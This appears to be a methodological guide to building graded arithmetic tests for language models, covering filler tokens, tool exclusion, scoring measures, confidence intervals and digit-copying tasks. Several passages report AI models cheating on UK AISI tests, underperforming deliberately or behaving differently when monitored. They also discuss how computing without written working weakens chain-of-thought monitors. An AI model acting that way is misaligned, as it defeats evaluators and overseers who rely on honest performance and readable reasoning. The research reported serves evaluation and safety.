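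Brauer and colleagues examined what two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, computed over the filler. One task was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 and 6. Across many such questions, the first number tended to appear in the model's internal state early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the models got a question wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing. In those cases the models had recalled the facts but failed at the addition. A graded test is meant to distinguish these kinds of failure from the answers alone.

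Some of the gain from filler may not come from extra calculation. On multiplication without examples, the small improvement remained when Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B from consulting the question while it processed the filler. The prompt's wording seems to matter less. When Greenblatt told Claude Opus 4.5 that filler would follow but left it out, the model scored 45.8% on the competition problems, almost the same as the 45.2% with the ordinary prompt. Real filler gave about 51% whether or not the prompt explained it.

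Baherwani and colleagues repeated the plain version of the arithmetic test with their own expressions and got 45.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, close to Greenblatt's figure. So testers can reproduce a no-working score if they keep the layout the same. It makes sense to report the plain layout as the main result and add a run with the problem repeated, since the plain score understates what a model can do if repetition adds 13 points. Testers who try several layouts and keep the best should choose it on one set of questions and take the score from another.

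### Setting a budget for written working

If the model may write out its working, the prompt should tell it to work through the problem and put the final answer on its own line, so that the scoring program doesn't pick up an intermediate result. A prompt that prescribes a method, such as column addition from the right, tests whether the model can follow that method, while one that leaves the choice open tests whether it can get the answer by any method. Scores can differ between the two, and the steps are easy to compare between models only when the method is prescribed.

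The tester should choose the token limit as carefully as the prompt. In the study of single-token number embeddings, GPT-5 on its maximal setting averaged 8,749 tokens per multiplication, so a limit of 4,000 would cut off many of its replies before they reached an answer. Those replies count as failures for someone buying a system with that limit, but they don't show that the model multiplied wrongly. The tester should count them separately and rerun a sample with a higher limit to see whether the original limit lowered the score.

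Visible working lets the tester find the first wrong step. Hidden reasoning usually leaves only a token count, which the tester can still use to check whether two models had comparable room for working and whether a model's effort changed between levels. A model that uses 200 tokens on an addition and 9,000 on a multiplication has in effect done the two levels under different conditions, even though its setting never changed.

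### Allowing tools, or making sure there are none

A test of tool use should log what the model sent to the calculator and what the calculator returned. Suppose a model gets 40 of 1,000 invoice questions wrong. If it never called the calculator in 30 of those, the developer can force a call every time. If it sent the wrong operands, forcing a call won't help, because the fault lies in reading or planning. The tester should also state whether calling the tool was optional, because if it was, the score depends partly on whether the model decided to use it.

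For the other two conditions, the tester has to keep tools out. The safest way is to run an open-weight model on a machine that gives it no way to run code. With a closed model, the tester should send questions through the developer's programming interface with no tools in the request, not through a chat app, which may have code execution switched on by default. Telling the model not to use a tool is not enough. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all the models it checked sometimes took shortcuts that the rules of its hacking tests forbade. The Next Web, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates of 11.4% of 475 runs for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those tests did not measure arithmetic, but a calculator is an obvious shortcut in a multiplication test.

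Nobody outside the company can see everything that happens on its servers, so a careful tester also looks for signs of a calculator in the answers. One way is to include a few very long multiplications. Multiplying two 40-digit numbers on paper takes 1,600 single-digit products, while a program does it exactly in an instant. Baherwani and colleagues report that even five-digit multiplication is beyond the leading models of mid-2026 without working. If a model gets the 40-digit products right at once, with no hidden tokens in the log, another program very probably did the calculation. Another sign is accuracy that stays flat as numbers get longer, because a model's own accuracy normally falls.

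Some calculators also make a characteristic rounding error. Many programs store numbers in double precision, which holds about 16 digits. The exact value of 94906267 × 94906267 is 9007199515875289, but double precision gives 9007199515875288. The last digit has to be 9 because 7 × 7 is 49, and someone multiplying on paper would rarely get it wrong. One such answer proves nothing, but a series of long products that all match double-precision rounding would be strong evidence of a calculator. The check misses programs that handle whole numbers exactly, as Python does. None of these checks can prove that a closed model used no tool, and the tester should list in the write-up which ones they ran.

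### How much can a model compute unseen?

Much of the recent work on how models score without written working comes from safety researchers. Companies often use one AI system to monitor another, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor typically reads both the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them. A model that can work out more without writing anything down leaves less reasoning for such a monitor to read.

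Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended Greenblatt's work to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. "No-CoT" means no chain of thought, or written working. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, and blocked written reasoning with prompts and with software that accepts only output in a given format. They measured or estimated how long a person would need for each question, often using estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against this time and found the time at which the model had a 50% success rate. This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year, though the data are consistent with a doubling time anywhere from 167 to 691 days.

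These minutes don't directly measure how much arithmetic a model can do, because the people in the comparison had a calculator. Multiplying two long numbers took them seconds, so a model could get much better at exact multiplication without moving far along the scale. Ward and colleagues therefore also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, without writing out any reasoning itself.

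A September 2026 follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. The researchers instructed it to reply from "immediate-recall mode" and set reasoning to low, and the log recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the curve no longer fitted well and gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. They settled on a range of eight minutes to an hour, which includes AISI's figure for mathematics alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that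 would take six minutes at most.

On the arithmetic benchmark in the suite, GPT-5.5 and Astra both scored 100% with no working. Baherwani and colleagues measured 99.8% for GPT-5.5 on expressions like Greenblatt's, where GPT-5.2 scored 23.2%. Expressions with two-digit numbers and up to seven operations can no longer distinguish the newest models, so a no-working test for them needs longer operands or more steps. On the competition problems, GPT-5.5 scored only 39% and Astra 77%. Layout still matters for the strongest models, since filler up to 500 raised Astra's score by another 12 points.

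Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, partly because a reasoning model may do worse when forced to answer in an unfamiliar way. A low score in any condition can also reflect low effort or deliberate underperformance rather than inability, and AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when monitored.

Astra also changes what the no-working condition restricts. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats press reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model run through some of its layers repeatedly before choosing a token. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does a base model that is better at predicting text. With a recurrent-depth design, a log of zero reasoning tokens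 still shows that the model wrote no working, but the model may have run through some layers more than once per token. Comparing Astra with an older model under the no-working condition therefore controls for written working but not for the amount of internal computation.

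## Scoring answers and deciding how many questions to ask

After a model replies, a program has to find the answer in the reply and check whether it is right. The tester should set the rules for both steps before looking at any results, because each rule can change the score.

### From a reply to a number

It is safest to ask for the answer in a fixed format and read only that part of the reply. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) asked for one JSON object (a standard data format) containing only the answer in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, an updated version of the 2025 paper on single-token embeddings. *Number Cookbook* had GPT-4o write "The answer is" and then the number. The tester should count broken formats separately from wrong arithmetic, because a model can multiply correctly and still leave out a bracket.

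Bie and colleagues used a more lenient rule for their additions. Their program deletes all commas, then picks the run of digits closest to the correct sum. It measures closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. If the correct sum is 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counts as correct. This does little harm when the model writes only one number, as their prompt requested. It could do a lot of harm when the model shows its working, because a model that reaches the correct answer of 1,692 for 47 × 36 halfway through and then ends on 1,682 would pass.

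The same rule rejects "1 234", although many countries put a space between thousands. A German writer would use 1.234, which most programs read as slightly more than one. It is best to ask for digits without separators but still accept harmless variants, such as commas, 2.50 for 2.5, or 5.04e4 for 50400. At a level that tests notation, the answer must also be in the requested form, so 50400 is wrong if the question asked for scientific notation.

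Answers that don't come out exactly need a stated precision. For example, 1 ÷ 47 is 0.0212765957…, which gives 0.0212766 when rounded to six significant digits and 0.0212765 when cut off there. The prompt should give the number of digits and say that the last one is rounded. If a model writes 0.02127659574, the scoring program can round it before marking, and the tester can record the ignored instruction separately. It is best to leave out answers that fall exactly halfway between two rounded values, because rounding rules treat these ties differently. Rounding 0.125 to two significant digits gives 0.13 by the usual school rule but 0.12 by the default rule in Python's decimal module, which rounds ties to the even digit.

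### Exact match and partial credit

Suppose a model answers 1825094 to 4729 × 386. The correct product is 1825394, so the hundreds digit is wrong. With *y* for the correct answer and *ŷ* for the model's, the common measures work out as follows:

- Exact match is 1 if every required digit is right and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.
- Digit match is the number of digits that are right in their place, divided by the number of digits in *y*. Here it is 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.
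- Difference in length is the number of digits by which *ŷ* is longer or shorter than *y*. Here it is 0.
- Relative error is |*ŷ* − *y*| ÷ |*y*|. Here it is 300 ÷ 1825394, or 0.016%.
- log-sMAPE starts from a similar ratio, *s* = |*ŷ* − *y*| ÷ (|*y*| + |*ŷ*|), and is −log₁₀(*s*) ÷ *M*, capped at 1, where *M* is the largest number of significant digits in the test. With *M* = 7 it is 4.09 ÷ 7, or 0.58.

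Kreitner and colleagues proposed log-sMAPE because ordinary relative error makes digit mistakes look negligible. An error in the fourth significant digit may change the answer by only one part in ten thousand. The logarithm turns that ratio into a count of digits, so the 4.09 above corresponds to the four correct digits, 1825, before the first error. Their formula also adds a tiny constant to *s* so that a perfect answer, for which *s* is zero, scores 1.

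They set *M* to 15 because their answers had up to 15 significant digits, but this makes scores on shorter answers hard to interpret. With *M* = 15, the answer 1825395, which is off by one in the last digit, scores 0.44, while the correct answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores 0.94 with *M* = 7, so scores with different values of *M* are not comparable.

All the answers below fail exact match, but the other measures rank them very differently.

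| Answer to 4729 × 386 | Fault | Digit match | Difference in length | Relative error | log-sMAPE (*M* = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825094 | Wrong middle digit | 86% | 0 | 0.016% | 0.58 |
| 9825394 | Wrong first digit | 86% | 0 | 438% | 0.02 |
| 1830000 | Rounded to three digits | 29% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.41 |
| 182594 | One digit left out | 29% | 1 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 18253940 | Extra zero | 0% | 1 | 900% | 0.01 |

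Digit match gives the first two answers the same score, though one is off by 300 and the other by eight million. In scientific notation, one wrong digit in the exponent can make an answer ten times too large, as when a model writes 4.73 × 10⁵ instead of 4.73 × 10⁴, and three of the four digits still match. Relative error has the opposite weakness, because it gives a good score to an answer that is close but not exact. An answer of 1830000 is well within 1% of the product, which is accurate enough for a rough budget but not for an invoice.

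Digit match also depends on how the numbers are aligned. *Number Cookbook* lines up whole numbers from the right and decimal places from the left, and counts missing digits as wrong. An extra zero shifts every digit and brings digit match to 0%, even though all the significant digits are correct. A model that answers 9,999 instead of 10,000 to 4,527 + 5,473 also scores 0%, although it is off by only one. In the paper's example, a model writes 425.925535321 instead of 31415.92653582. Eight of the 13 digits match, a score of 62%, although the answer is more than 70 times too small. The difference in length is 3, because two digits are missing before the decimal point and one is extra after it.

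Exact match should be the main score in a test of exact calculation, and the other measures can help show what went wrong. In *Number Cookbook*'s 2024 results, GPT-4o's answers to long whole-number additions had about the right length but more and more wrong digits. When models had to pick the larger of two very long decimals, their answers were often 30 to 60 digits too long or too short. Under exact match alone, both would count only as failures. The paper also reports the greatest number length at which a model stays above 90% accuracy and the greatest at which it stays above 10%, which together summarize how performance falls as numbers get longer.

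### When gradual progress looks sudden

Under exact match, small error rates per digit add up. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets an *L*-digit answer right with probability *pᴸ*. For a 15-digit answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per digit | Exact match on 15 digits |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 86% |

Going from 95% to 99% per digit nearly doubles the exact-match score. This effect was central to a 2023 dispute over "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) tested four sizes of model from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, exact match rose sharply with model size, but scoring the same replies by edit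 distance showed smooth improvement. Asking more questions also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero got a few right. On 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero.

Jason Wei, who co-wrote the paper that defined emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, Wei argued, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei also saw no substantial evidence that smoother measures on small models could predict when larger ones would start getting exact answers. This objection is stronger because prediction is the main practical reason to prefer a smooth measure.

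Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes the results split into a high group and a low group, and the split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure of the probability the model gave to the correct digits. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, but a series with one model per size could jump from the low group to the high one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked outside arithmetic and found thresholds on two multiple-choice exams that also appeared under continuous measures. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the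 Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

In a graded test, differences in answer length can create a false gap between levels. The sum of two five-digit numbers has five or six digits, while their product has nine or ten. A model that gets 97% of digits right at both levels would score about 83% on six-digit answers and 74% on ten-digit ones. Before attributing the difference to multiplication, the tester can estimate the accuracy per digit by taking the *L*-th root of each exact-match score, where *L* is the number of digits in the answer. This is only a rough check because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, digits are not really independent.

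### How precise is a score?

A score on 500 questions estimates how the model would do on all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the score's standard error. For right-or-wrong answers, this is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the share correct and *n* is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At 50% correct, that is about ±9.8 percentage points with 100 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. Halving the interval requires four times as many questions.

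The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where scores on many arithmetic levels fall. If a model gets 100 out of 100 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a 3% error rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. So 100 correct answers in a row rule out only error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence takes about 300 correct answers in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

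Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For *k* correct answers out of *n*, its 95% limits are:

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*) ÷ *n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

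For 100 out of 100, this gives 96.3% to 100%. It is as easy to compute as the ordinary interval and gives almost the same result on large tests, so a tester can use it throughout.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Asking 100 questions five times each produces 500 answers but much less information than asking 500 different questions. The same is true of asking one sum in 15 phrasings. On MGSM, a benchmark that translates each school maths problem into several languages, Miller found that the standard error nearly doubled after accounting for the repetition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) repeatedly draws random samples of questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together, to see how much the result varies. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes standard methods for grouped questions. New arithmetic questions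 are very easy to write, so adding them is usually better than repeating old ones. Repeats are useful for finding out whether a model always fails a particular question or only sometimes.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, because a lower temperature can change the score. For example, a model that gives the right one-token answer 60% of the time may give it every time at temperature zero.

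### Comparing two conditions

When two models or conditions share the same questions, comparing the answers question by question is much more sensitive than comparing totals. Suppose a model answers 500 questions twice, once with the plain layout and once with the problem repeated:

| | Repeated: right | Repeated: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: right | 238 | 12 |
| Plain: wrong | 32 | 218 |

The model scores 54% with repetition and 50% with the other layout on the same 500 questions. The layout made no difference on 456 of them, so the comparison depends on the other 44. The model answered 32 of those correctly only with repetition and 12 only with the other layout. If the scores had come from separate sets of questions, the uncertainty on the difference would be about ±6.2 points, and a four-point gain could easily be chance.

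McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be due to chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the version (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. Here it gives 19² ÷ 44, or 8.2, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The paired interval for the gain is about 4 ± 2.6 points.

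An exact version of the test is safer when the two methods disagree on only a few questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 shared questions, in which a new method corrects eight wrong answers and gets one previously right answer wrong. The test treats these nine disagreements as coin tosses. A fair coin would produce a split of eight to one or more uneven, in either direction, 3.9% of the time.

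The number of questions needed to compare conditions depends on how often their outcomes differ. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to about 7.85 × *d* ÷ δ², where *d* is the share of questions with different outcomes and δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. Detecting a three-percentage-point difference takes about 870 questions if outcomes differ on 10% of them, and about 1,740 if they differ on 20%. Miller's example gives 969, but it assumes that each question gets a continuous score based on the model's probabilities.

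Bie and colleagues asked 100 questions at each length, which gives an imprecise score for any single length but is adequate for a curve over 100 lengths. For a series with six levels, four lengths and two conditions, asking 500 questions per combination means collecting 24,000 replies. That is affordable if the model gives only its answers, but may be too expensive if it also writes out its working. A tester could start with 100 questions per combination, then ask a fixed number more for the comparisons that matter most. They should choose those comparisons in advance, because among 48 comparisons with no real difference, we would expect two or three to look significant at the 5% level.

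### Checking the answer key and the scorer

Asking more questions doesn't correct an error in the answer key. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), which asked 67 models to multiply seven pairs of numbers, had such an error. The hardest product was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which is 121,932,631,112,635,269. The original key gave 121932631112635260 because JavaScript stores ordinary numbers in double precision, which cannot hold all 18 digits. An exact comparison would therefore have marked the correct answer wrong. sanand0 fixed the key on 15 June 2026 but did not rerun the older models, so the May 2025 finding that no model solved this product is poor evidence that none could.

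Double precision can also make wrong answers pass. If the scoring program converts answers to this format before comparing them, 9007199254740993 and 9007199254740992 become the same number. Even short decimals can cause errors, because the format cannot store most decimals exactly. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a strict comparison with 0.3 fails. Kreitner and colleagues give a worse example, in which the mean of 10¹⁴, 10⁻⁵ and −10¹⁴ comes out as 0 because the small number is lost when the program adds it to the large one. They avoided such cases when generating their questions.

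Exact integer or decimal arithmetic is better than binary floating point for computing the answer key. Python's ordinary integers have no size limit, and its decimal module lets the user set the number of digits. Numbers should go into that module as text, as in Decimal("0.1"), because Decimal(0.1) keeps the binary error. For divisions and roots, the program should calculate well beyond the required precision and round once at the end.

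Before testing a model, the tester should run the scorer on made-up replies: correct answers in every accepted format, answers with one wrong digit, and replies that mention the right number but give another as the final answer. A second program, written separately, can check the answer key. After the test, any question on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key is worth checking by hand. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also compares two sets of replies from the same model under the same conditions. If the analysis keeps finding a significant difference between them, the scoring or the statistics are wrong.

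## Copying numbers and finding digits

Every later level requires a model to read digits and write them down again, so a copying error can look like a calculation error. Suppose a model answers 4729 × 386 with 1849712 instead of 1825394. Five of the seven digits are wrong because the model swapped two digits of the first number and then correctly multiplied 4792 × 386.

A model that writes out its working also has to copy the result into its final answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examined this step in two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, on problems they almost always got right. The experiment added a wrong number at the end of the working. The models gave that number as their answer about 95% of the time when it was one away from the correct result, and 87 to 88% of the time when it was random. A model that copies whatever number comes last could calculate the correct result, then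 do a side calculation and report that number instead.

### The questions and how to vary them

The copying level needs several kinds of question, because a model can pass one and fail another:

| Task | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a number | Repeat 5092275518 | 5092275518 |
| Repeat a list | Repeat 5092, 275, 518 | 5092, 275, 518 |
| Find a digit from the left | Which digit is third from the left in 5092275518? | 9 |
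| Find a digit from the right | Which digit is third from the right in 5092275518? | 5 |
| Count all digits | How many digits does 5092275518 have? | 10 |
| Count one digit | How many times does 5 occur in 5092275518? | 3 |

*Number Cookbook* has similar questions for finding and counting digits. The copying tasks should cover the length of every operand and answer in the later levels. If the multiplication level goes up to two 20-digit numbers, the answers have up to 40 digits, so the copying tasks should include 40-digit numbers too. Doubling the length a few more times is also useful, to see how much longer a number the model can copy.

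The tester should also vary how much the digits repeat. Fewer than one in ten random 16-digit numbers contain the same three-digit sequence twice, but calculations produce much more repetition. For example, 1 ÷ 7 is 0.142857142857…, and 4 × 10¹² has twelve zeros in a row. The tests at each length should therefore include random numbers, numbers with repeated blocks and numbers that repeat a single digit.

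In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced intermediate cases with letters, using a simple method that works equally well with digits. A program picks a symbol, repeats it for a random number of places, then picks again. Longer average runs give more repetition.

### How a model copies

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to copy a string. The model can copy by position, working out that it is about to write, for example, the seventh digit and fetching the seventh digit of the source. It can also copy by context, finding where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the source and writing whatever comes next.

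Matching by context works well on a number such as 5830917264. After writing 583, the model finds 583 in the source and sees that 0 comes next. The last three digits written are then 830, which are followed by 9 in the source, and so on. Every three-digit sequence in the number occurs only once, so each has a single match.

Now take 4714714719, which consists of the block 471 three times and then a 9. If the model matches its last three digits, it faces the same choice after every block:

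| Written so far | Last three digits | What follows them in the source | Correct next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 471 | 471 | 4, 4 or 9 | 4 |
| 471471 | 471 | 4, 4 or 9 | 4 |
| 471471471 | 471 | 4, 4 or 9 | 9 |

A model that uses the third match too early writes 4719 and leaves out two blocks. One that uses an earlier match after the third block writes 471 a fourth time. Within a block, the ambiguity causes no errors because every match gives the same next digit. This kind of copying therefore tends to drop or add whole blocks, while the individual digits look right.

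Matching a longer sequence helps only if the match reaches back to the start of the repetition. After the model has copied the first two blocks of 471 from 4714714719, the last six digits are 471471, which occur twice in the source, followed once by 4 and once by 9. In a string of 300 identical digits, even a match of 200 digits would not determine the model's position. Three-digit tokens don't solve the problem either, since 471 · 471 · 471 · 9 still contains three identical tokens.

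Copying a number by position is harder for a language model than it sounds, because the distance between a digit and its copy depends on the length of the number. If each digit is one token, a copied digit comes ten tokens after its source in a 10-digit number and sixteen tokens after it in a 16-digit number, plus any text between the number and its copy. Most models encode the distance between tokens, so they cannot learn one fixed distance that works for every number.

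Wen and colleagues proved that a single-layer model with the usual kinds of position encoding cannot copy every string of zeros and ones up to five symbols long. Two layers are enough in principle, so large models have the capacity to copy by position. Wen and colleagues think that training instead leads large models to mix copying by position with matching context. In their experiments, small models trained only on random strings copied such strings perfectly but did badly on strings made up mostly of one symbol, as one would expect if the models had learned to match context.

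The best evidence that position encoding affects copying comes from two models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in their encoding. The standard model treated text as one long line, while the other arranged it in rows and columns so that each copied symbol was a fixed number of columns from its source. After the same training, the standard model correctly copied 8.7% of highly repetitive strings of about 2,000 symbols, and the other copied 98.1%.

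When every symbol in a string is the same, the only difficulty in copying it is knowing when to stop. Guo and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, using five common ways of handling position. On strings of nearly 2,000 identical letters, none of the five averaged more than 26% correct. In a related experiment, a model predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end of the string in the right place.

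### Where large models fail

Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. They ran GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with medium reasoning, Gemini with low and medium reasoning, and the other two with reasoning off. Each model had to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and kind of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on repeated letters.

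In the most extreme example, Qwen3.5 was asked to copy 300 b's and returned 79,984 characters. That is almost exactly four characters per token at the 20,000-token limit, so the model probably continued until the software cut it off. In other cases it stopped too early or returned nothing. It gave 112 empty replies to the 500 strings with repetition and none to the 250 random strings. The empty replies count as copying failures, but they are a different fault from copying a letter incorrectly.

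Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. They set reasoning to low for Gemini and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen, but list no setting for the other two. There were two main tasks:

- **Binary strings.** The models copied strings of 128 to 4,095 units, built from two symbols, with 50 strings in each of five length bands. In one version, 95% of the symbols were the same. In the other, a program repeatedly doubled a string by writing it twice with a random symbol in between, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0101010 or 0100010.
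- **Number lists.** The models turned 200, 300, 400 or 500 measurements, each with two decimal places, into a list in Python format. The measurements came from simulated oscillations that repeated every two to ten values. There were 50 lists of each length.

Every model made errors on both tasks, and accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. Both tasks contain a lot of repetition, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models copy ordinary numbers.

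Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition while keeping the length fixed at 1,000 symbols. They filled each string by repeating a block of four to ten symbols, then flipped each symbol with a small probability. With a block of ten and a flip probability of 5%, about 60% of the blocks stay intact. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all became less accurate as more blocks stayed intact.

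Length can cause failures even without repetition. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SepSeq*, asked two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B to copy lists of random numbers with three decimal places, such as 1.234. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Thinking version reasons first. With 50 lists in each band, they scored as follows:

| Numbers in the list | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2–32 | 100% | 100% |
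| 33–128 | 100% | 72% |
| 129–256 | 100% | 32% |
| 257–512 | 14% | 0% |
| 513–1,024 | 0% | 0% |

A list of 256 such numbers has about 1,000 digits, so the Instruct model could copy far more than a normal arithmetic question requires. The Thinking model's lower scores suggest that written working doesn't always help. However, a single extra space or line break counted as a failure, so the scores don't show how many replies had the right numbers in the wrong format.

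*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer numbers, each with 28 digits. Eleven open models had to write Python code containing 100, 300 or 500 of them. Each model made about 200 attempts at each list length. With 100 numbers, gpt-oss-120b copied the whole list correctly every time and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 94.5% of attempts, while the much larger Mistral Large 123B never did. With 300 or 500 numbers, no model produced a perfect copy. The best attempt at 500 contained 271 of the numbers.

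Small errors adding up, as they do over the digits of a long answer, can't explain the results for gpt-oss-120b. Its perfect attempts at lists of 100 numbers contain about 20,000 correctly copied numbers, which suggests an error rate below about 0.015% per number. At that rate, at least 95% of its lists of 300 should have been perfect, but none were.

Errors in longer lists must have another cause. Haque and colleagues found that some replies contained many of the numbers but not all, possibly because the model hit an output limit. They did not analyse the raw replies, so they could not confirm this. In other replies the model lost track altogether, with none of the required numbers appearing in 45% of the attempts at 300 numbers and 57% of those at 500. Ruling out the output limit as a cause requires a high limit, since 500 of these numbers need at least 5,500 tokens at three digits per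 token, not counting any surrounding code.

### Finding and counting digits

A model that can repeat a number may still be unable to find a given digit in it. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the item at a given place in a short list, counting from the start or from the end. The models saw three solved examples and answered without writing out any steps. On lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start but only 16.1% when counting from the end. It could count the letters in such lists almost perfectly, so poor counting doesn't explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last of four letters wrong 27% of the time.

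Written reasoning helped the larger models. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on four such tasks rose from 63% to 94%. Two smaller Qwen models improved little or got slightly worse.

These were lists of separate letters, but the result matters for numbers because arithmetic depends on digit positions counted from the right. Lookups from the left and from the right therefore need separate scores. A model that scores low from the right may still be able to add, because addition requires matching units with units and tens with tens, but not turning the words "third from the right" into a position. A lookup failure is a reason to examine how the model lines up digits, while a copying failure makes all the later scores hard to interpret.

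Finding a digit by its position is harder when tokens hold several digits. *CharBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy at picking out a character by its position fell sharply as the token containing that character got longer. If 5092275518 splits into 509 · 227 · 551 · 8, the third digit from the right is the second digit of the third token, so finding it requires information about the digits within that token.

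Counting has the same problem. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked open models how many characters a string contained. Without reasoning or solved examples, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that formed a single token and 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. Longer words are harder to count, but length explains only part of the gap. Random strings of the same lengths as the words split into more, shorter tokens, and where the two kinds of string clearly differed in difficulty, the random ones were usually easier. A model with single-digit tokens can find the length of a number by counting tokens, while one with three-digit tokens also has to know how many digits each token holds. Accuracy also rose with model size. With four solved examples and no reasoning, the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%.

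Long runs of one digit are even harder. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how many identical items 205 models could count before they were wrong more often than right. The median was 50 and the highest was 627. Turning reasoning on did not change the median in 77 models that allowed both settings, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Two models could copy a few hundred identical items into a tool call, more than they could count.

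The separator also made a large difference. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs. A limit of 19 is low enough to matter in arithmetic, since 10²⁴ has 24 zeros. Questions about the number of zeros should use the same notation as the powers-of-ten level, and their results should stay separate from those for random digits.

### Using copying to check later levels

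Copying should be nearly perfect at every length that the later levels use, under the same condition and in the same format. An accuracy of 99% is too low, because a model that copies ten numbers while working through a problem would make a copying error in about 10% of its solutions. At 99.9%, the figure is about 1%. Confirming an error rate this low takes about 3,000 correct copies, but each one is short and takes little compute.

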